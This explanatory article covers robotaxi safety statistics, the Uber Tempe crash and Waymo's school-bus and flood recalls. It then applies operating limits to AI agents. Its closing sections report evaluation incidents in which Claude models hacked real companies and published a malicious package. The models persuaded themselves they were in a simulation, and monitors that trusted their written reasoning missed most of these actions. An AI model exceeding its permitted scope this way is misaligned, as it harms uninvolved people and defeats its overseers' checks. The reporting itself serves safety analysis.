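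Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test driving before release. That is still true for a new company with 100 cars. But Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would take five or six years to cover 1.1 billion miles and more than 50 years to cover 11 billion.

Testing for injuries takes far fewer miles because injuries are more common. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

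### New software and new roads

These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo's published record combines every software release since its driverless service began. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse.

Both points are fair, but there is still little evidence about the newest software itself. Suppose a new release drives 24 million miles in its first six weeks. At the fleet's past rate, we would expect about 0.3 crashes causing serious injury. If the release were five times as dangerous, we would expect 1.3, and would still have a one in four chance of seeing none. Counting crashes with any injury gives an earlier warning, because the fleet would normally have about 16 in that distance and a doubling would probably stand out,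 but a fault that causes only rare, severe crashes would not stand out in that count.

A wider domain also weakens the record, because it adds driving that the record doesn't cover. Millions of miles on city streets are good evidence of how a vehicle drives there, but they include no merging at 65 mph. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem for insurers pricing coverage for a fleet that moves onto new roads. Favarò and colleagues would count older data only where it is still relevant to how the new release behaves, which requires judging how much has changed.

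### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest data cover 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
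| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

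The 95% figure implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance makes the estimate uncertain. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The injury figure is based on about 182 crashes, so its range is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

Results for a single city can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles the expected number for human drivers is ten, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

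The estimate for serious crashes has been fairly stable, at 92% in the release covering 170 million miles, 94% in the data to March 2026 and 95% in the current release. Waymo announced in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, a figure estimated from the benchmark by assuming one injured person per crash.

### What an outside study found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, though it found a smaller reduction. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

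The researchers spent most of their effort making the reports comparable. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and events off public roads, then read each remaining account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and left. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the qualifying crashes, few enough that, allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

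The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco and Austin:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate (injury crashes) | IIHS's estimate (police-reportable crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
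| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

IIHS had little data for Austin, where the service began in 2024. In San Francisco, the gap may arise partly because the IIHS figure includes crashes that damaged only property. The size of the reduction in each city depends mainly on Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate, which varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's injury rate varies little.

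Both studies measure the whole system, including its sensors, rules, objectives, speed limits, remote staff and choice of roads, and neither isolates the effect of any one limit. Rear-end crashes show why isolating one is hard. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. Either a rule about following distance or a driving system that doesn't get distracted would produce that pattern.

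Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found much the same across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. This comparison doesn't require mileage, which is useful because Waymo is the only large operator that publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

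### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, so the comparison measures the change its cars make. It would also like a comparison with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, offers a partial answer. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

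In another respect, the benchmark may be too strict for Waymo. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says the share of driving its cars do overnight is about four times the average person's. Crash rates are higher overnight, but the benchmark can't account for this because the public mileage data don't separate night from day.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If people fail to report some of those crashes, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger than it reports.

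Robotaxis also drive without passengers, which lowers their injury rate. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. The driverless figure was 44% when a passenger was on board, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. This shows that the cars have fewer hard collisions, not just fewer occupants.

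The lack of freeway data is a harder objection to answer, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The 82% figure doesn't apply to snow or unmapped rural roads either.

The cars have also driven too few miles for an estimate of their death rate. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. Deaths have probably fallen too, since many of the crashes that cause serious injuries also cause deaths, but the large fall in serious injuries doesn't establish by how much. An unusual fault that seldom injures people but usually kills them when it does could also occur despite the fall in injuries.

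Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports. One gap is that these rates exclude harm without a collision, such as when a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen argue that even a perfect measurement of average harm would leave out part of what safety means. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reasonably find this unacceptable, because the technology would protect everyone else by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The total number of deaths would hide that shift. Waymo's figures show no such shift, since injuries to pedestrians fell even more than injuries overall.

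A company could design a car to roll through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if this prevented some rear-end collisions, the company would have designed the car to break the law, and it would be negligent if the car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected.

Koopman and Widen define acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case. One constraint may be a low average risk. Others can protect particular groups, require the car to obey particular laws, or forbid a pattern of harm such as repeatedly obstructing fire crews. Koopman and Widen also count harm to society as a loss even when there is no crash, and they require the car to respond acceptably when it is outside its operational design domain. Under this definition, entering closed freeway lanes or passing stopped school buses is a safety failure regardless of the fleet's injury rate.

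Favarò and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say the choice between average results and correct behaviour in single events is a false one, and Waymo's criteria include both. American regulators also act on specific defects without first determining whether the fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

The main objection is that enforcing a constraint can lead to more deaths. If a regulator takes a fleet off the road over one fault, some passengers will travel with human drivers who crash more often. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the net benefit, but they don't offer a rule for deciding how large a reduction is acceptable. Their argument is strongest when a company can correct the fault, or keep its cars away from the situation, while continuing the rest of the service. A low injury rate is then a reason to keep the cars running elsewhere, but it doesn't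 justify leaving the fault in place.

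## Failures in unusual situations

Limits usually fail for one of four reasons. The designers may not have written a rule for the situation. The car may not recognise a situation that should trigger a rule, as when Cruise's software misjudged where a woman was after a collision and the car pulled over with her underneath. The company may have switched off a safeguard. Or the car may leave its permitted conditions without detecting it, as Waymo's cars did in closed freeway lanes.

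Several of these failures can happen in one crash. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software lacked a rule it needed and misclassified what it detected, and the company had disabled the automatic emergency braking that might have compensated for both failures.

### The Tempe crash of March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

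| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
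| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, at about 107 metres. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 44 mph stops in about 28 metres. But the software failed to predict where she would go. Each time it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it assumed unknown objects were stationary.

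Uber's software had no rule that assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Elaine Herzberg's mid-block crossing was unusual for Uber's software but not for its test drivers. They told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber knew about the hazard and relied on its drivers to deal with it.

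### The brakes that Uber had disabled

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, though no alarm sounded when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. In this case it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently with 0.2 seconds left, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

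Removing the pause alone would have made little difference. Uber also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact would have been at about 23 mph, which an adult is much more likely to survive.

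The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake automatically for pedestrians. It was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

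That left the employee to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the provider's records, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. When police repeated the drive at night, an officer in the same car could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet away.

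The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, and she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and it seldom checked video from the driver-facing camera.

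Uber's operating limits did not prevent the crash, because they allowed the car to drive at up to 45 mph by day or night and excluded only highways, heavy rain and snow. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and a maximum speed of 25 mph, at which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

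Uber also removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's braking system on and made the software remember where an object had been when its classification changed. The revised software could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This result shows that the repairs worked for the crash that prompted them, but it is weak evidence that they would work in the next unusual situation. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

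### A school-bus rule that another rule overrode

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and along the other side past the stop sign. A news report prompted the federal regulator to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

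Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

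The earlier releases had the same feature without this behaviour, so testing either part alone could have missed the problem. Waymo had a rule about school buses, and the cars often recognised the bus and stopped, but the software then ranked clearing the way for the bus above staying stopped for it. This mistake in ranking rules doesn't fit neatly into any of the four causes.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it had already installed new software on all the cars so that they no longer prioritized avoiding blockages over waiting for the bus. Waymo said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

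### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November. Waymo's count was lower, at 12, because it included only citations that the company attributed to this fault. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. But Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so those five don't prove that the new software failed.

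NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation that is clearer evidence. At 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

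Here the rule existed and the car had obeyed it, but the person who was supposed to confirm whether it applied got it wrong. Correcting the ranking of the rules could not have prevented this. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, so the incident doesn't contradict Waymo's claim to be better than people, but it shows that the recall had not ended the violations. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

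On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

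The fix may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the cars drove much further after it than before. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week, or 18 million miles in all. If the fleet averaged 3 million miles a week from then until the end of March, it covered another 57 million. Even if the fix had cut the rate of violations by two thirds, about half of them would have come after it.

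Investigators need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered in each period, and how many they passed illegally. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without that number, the public can tell that the illegal passing continued but not whether it became rarer.

Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to record and report the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that do this, but a district without them would miss many violations.

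### Floodwater on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, says the cars tended to slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the defect may have been present for four years before this flood revealed it.

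This car had more information than the ones that entered closed freeway lanes, since it had detected the hazard, but it had no rule to stop in response. In effect, the software treated possible deep water as a soft constraint when it needed to be a hard one. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. The surface also hides the depth, so a car that continues until it is sure may already be in water that is too deep.

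Waymo restricted its operations the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, and the company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

The main advantage of the interim restriction is that it doesn't depend on the car judging the water correctly. However, someone has to predict where the water will be. People can use forecasts and maps of low-lying roads to do this for heavy rain, but not for a burst water main on a dry day.

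### Why rare situations keep appearing

Suppose a car meets a certain situation once in 10 million miles on average. How often a company meets it depends on how far its whole fleet drives:

| Fleet's weekly distance | Average time between encounters |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | About two years |
| 2 million miles | Five weeks |
| 4 million miles | Two and a half weeks |
| 20 million miles | Three and a half days |

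The first row is for 100 test cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, and over 4 million by March 2026. The last row shows how far 20,000 cars would drive at the same rate per car. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of that size.

NHTSA used similar reasoning in October 2025. It knew of only one school-bus incident, but judged from the fleet's mileage that earlier ones were likely.

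A fleet can meet more surprises each week even while its cars are improving, if its weekly mileage grows faster than the cars improve. Suppose one kind of dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, ten kinds each occur once in 10 million, and a hundred kinds each occur once in 100 million. A new car meets them at a combined rate of three per million miles. If engineers fix each kind perfectly after the first encounter, then after the fleet has driven 100 million miles, its cars will meet unfixed kinds about 0.37 times per million miles, roughly an eighth of the original rate.

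A test fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would at first have met about one surprise every three weeks. With improved cars but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, it would meet about three every two weeks. Almost all of these would be of the rarest kind, which the engineers had never seen. A company that wants fewer surprises each week therefore has to improve its cars faster than it expands its fleet.

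The situations an autonomous vehicle faces can change. A company that moves into a new city may meet heavier rain or different bus lights, and its own software updates can make a familiar situation dangerous, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Drivers meet school buses every day, so no amount of experience with rare events would have removed that fault in advance.

### What a fleet-wide update can repair

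After one car makes a mistake, its company can correct every car. Human drivers can't share what they learn this way. Waymo installed its school-bus update on all 3,067 cars in 12 days, outside its normal release schedule. Vehicle Safety Recalls, an unofficial tracker, lists six Waymo recalls from 2024 to June 2026, and the company filed two more that November.

An update can spread a fault just as quickly. Waymo deployed its August release widely in mid-September 2025, and according to its own monitoring, the first known violation happened on 22 September. The last cars received the correction eight weeks later. Releasing software to a small part of the fleet first reduces this danger, but only if those cars encounter the situation that triggers the fault before the rest get the update.

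An update can also fix only one of several causes of a behaviour. Waymo corrected the ranking that made its cars drive on, but a wrong answer from its remote staff had the same result. The cars may also have had trouble with the signals. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and that performance had improved materially since the update.

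It takes time to find out whether a repair has worked. The 12 citations came in about 18 million miles, or one per 1.5 million. To be 95% confident that an update had at least halved that rate, Waymo would have needed about 9 million miles without a citation, which took four and a half weeks to drive at the time. Waymo filed the recall a little over three weeks after the last installation. For a fault that appears once in 10 million miles, the same test would take 60 million miles.

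A company can keep its cars out of the situation while it waits for that evidence. Waymo did this on the day of the flood, and it restricted freeway driving before it had new software for construction zones.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to accept a similar restriction and stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The January violation happened on a school morning, and the district was still asking for the pause that week. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools made the same request.

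In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises Waymo for continuing to expose children to an avoidable danger after at least two failed attempts to fix it. Koopman was responding to Waymo's statement to an Austin TV station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That record is a reason to keep the cars running for most of the day, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could keep them off fast roads in flood weather and not off school routes for a few hours a day. A pause enforced by time and location would have worked whether the cars ranked the rules wrongly, failed to recognise the bus's lights or got a wrong answer from a remote worker.

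## Using operating limits and safety cases for other AI systems

A robotaxi company can specify where and when its cars may drive because every trip is the same kind of task. But the same model behind a chatbot or software agent might do tasks as different as drafting a contract and repairing a database. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, still proposed giving such models an operational design domain (ODD).

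### Khlaaf's five categories

Most audits test general properties of a model without specifying the conditions in which people will use it. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk this way, because there are too many possible uses. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

Khlaaf's version of the domain has five categories. The application is the field of use, with 17 sample fields ranging from law to human health. Users and agents include the people who rely on the model, those whose data went into it and anyone meant to check its output. The vector is the route by which harm could arise, such as the training data or an interface to other software. Protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion, identify groups that might suffer more than others. Assets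 are what an organisation must protect, including its data, money and computers.

Defining an operating domain doesn't replace the search for hazards. Khlaaf regards doing what people intend as an ordinary design requirement, which a system can meet while hurting someone, though many AI researchers equate it with safety. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

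Khlaaf scores each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, much as car engineers do. The paper does not specify how to estimate the probability, because engineers design a model's training process but not what the model learns.

### A written domain for a coding agent

Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its checkout page. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes should do no outside damage. Its domain might look like this:

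| Limit | What the domain permits | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Bug fixes and tests for the checkout page | The agent receives only tickets with that label |
| Users | Eight engineers on the payments team | The company's login system |
| Tools | Editing files, running tests, proposing changes | The sandbox contains no other tools |
| Data | The checkout code and invented customer records | The agent has no password for the live database |
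| Network | The code store and a library of approved packages | A firewall blocks every other address |

Tools and network access belong to Khlaaf's vector category, and the data belongs to the asset category. Protected characteristics affect the tests rather than the permissions. For example, a name field that rejects accented letters would exclude customers of some nationalities more than others, so the tests need to include names with accented letters.

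Every limit in the table is enforced outside the model, so it still applies if the agent misunderstands a ticket. A monitor outside the sandbox records each command and connection. Before a session starts, the monitor tries to reach a public website and the live database from inside the sandbox. If either responds, the session doesn't start.

The exit condition could be any attempt to connect to an unlisted address, any use of a password that the company didn't issue to the agent, or three blocked commands in a row. The agent also needs a way to report that it can't do the job, because otherwise it can only keep trying when a ticket is impossible.

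When the exit condition occurs, the fallback cancels the agent's passwords, freezes the sandbox for inspection and alerts an engineer. The shop keeps running the last approved version of its code, which serves as the minimal risk condition. This is easier than stopping a car, because nothing is moving and the old version still works. But if the agent has half finished reorganising a database, freezing it could leave the database unusable, just as stopping a car on a railway crossing could leave it in the path of a train. The agent should therefore reorganise a copy, which the company swaps in only when the reorganisation is complete.

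Some actions have no fallback. Nobody can unsend an email, and strangers may install a published software package within minutes. A person should approve such actions beforehand, or the operating domain should exclude them.

### Testing in proportion to use

Even a precise list of permitted conditions leaves out how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds those frequencies, because a learned system will always make some mistakes and its accuracy depends on the inputs people give it.

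Wiesbrock's simplest example is software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy. Another tester reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy for a customer there would be 90.7%. Neither tester used pictures in the proportions that the customer would meet.

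A real domain has many conditions that depend on one another. If it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, it could be both dark and rainy anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. Listing the probability of every combination by hand soon becomes unmanageable. In Wiesbrock's method, people supply the overall frequency of each condition and describe the main dependencies, such as warmer weather in summer. Software then calculates a complete set of probabilities. Testers can use the probabilities to draw representative cases, calculate how many they need, reweight old test results and check whether the training data are balanced.

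Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, which have to detect obstacles on the track. The demonstration shows that somebody can describe a complex domain in this way, but not that trains tested against the description have fewer collisions. Railways are also a favourable case, because tracks and signals change slowly. By contrast, users of a coding agent start giving it harder tickets as soon as they discover that it can do the easy ones.

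Representative tests can miss rare dangerous situations. If one request in 10,000 involves such a situation, a representative sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers would still need to seek out these situations, as car companies do in simulation.

### Two objections to the idea

One objection is that tasks described in language have no clear boundary. A road is either a freeway or not, but "fix the checkout page" could lead an agent to edit a tax calculation, read customers' complaints or write to a supplier. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, even when the same model serves all of them. That works for the shop, which has only one intended use. A company selling a chatbot to the public would have to assess very many uses, and its customers would still find others.

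For AI agents, it is better to limit actions than words. A firewall can check the address an agent tries to reach against a list without interpreting the text the agent is working from, much as a geofence checks a vehicle's position against a map. This does little to prevent harms caused by words, such as bad medical advice, because the harm comes from output the system is allowed to produce.

The other objection is that a learned system can't detect when it has left its domain, as happened when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes without recognising the closure. An outside check solves this only for boundaries that simple software can measure. Such software can check that a system has no internet connection, but not that it attacks only computers whose owners have agreed, because those computers can look identical to ones whose owners haven't. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,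 encountered both kinds of boundary in 2026.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open door

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. The exercises that went wrong came from an outside company, Irregular. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

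Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before correctly identifying the target as real and stopping.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, and it first tried to get a phone number so that it could set one up, even searching for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Mythos 5 then used to get into a database.

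In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The exercise lacked both the boundary described in its prompt and a working way for the model to end the task.

In the exercise that Opus 4.7 attempted, nobody had checked that the container was isolated from the internet. It had direct access, which a script could have detected in seconds by trying to load a public web page. Anthropic listed validating all internet paths and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

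In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had treated the internet as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

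The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 record. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same screen outputs without the rest of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore often recognise that it was outside its domain, but it didn't while it was trying to find a flag. Adding clues that the internet was real made it admit possible harm more often but didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

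Training may have contributed, because many training exercises are simulations and a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one. Researchers found that about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes included reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because the setting was simulated.

Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted area. Each model ran it 150 times, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the exercise used software designed to provoke the models, and the models were right when they concluded that they were in a simulation. But a working firewall is still necessary if a model is safe only when it correctly identifies the real world.

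### Monitors that believe the agent

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%. A monitor on a car has the same weakness if it takes its list of pedestrians from the planner it is supposed to check.

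Claude Code, the company's coding tool, has a monitor that can deny any action before it runs. After three denials in a row, the tool asks the user what to do. The monitor would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. If each action had the same independent chance of denial, three in a row would take on average about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. These numbers are rough because real denials tend to cluster, but they show how much an exit condition depends on its monitor. The research model's rate may be low because its attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor's instructions allowed.

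*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after the first disclosure, describes changes that include live monitors. These halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In later tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, although Anthropic had built them with that behaviour in mind.

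Checking the connection would not have been enough in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was their standard practice at the time. Nothing outside the model confined it to the permitted targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

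### How a risk report resembles a safety case

AI developers have begun to publish documents similar to a robotaxi company's safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might face under its own safety policy, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

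Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more formal argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed. Four smaller claims support the latter, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and direct tests.

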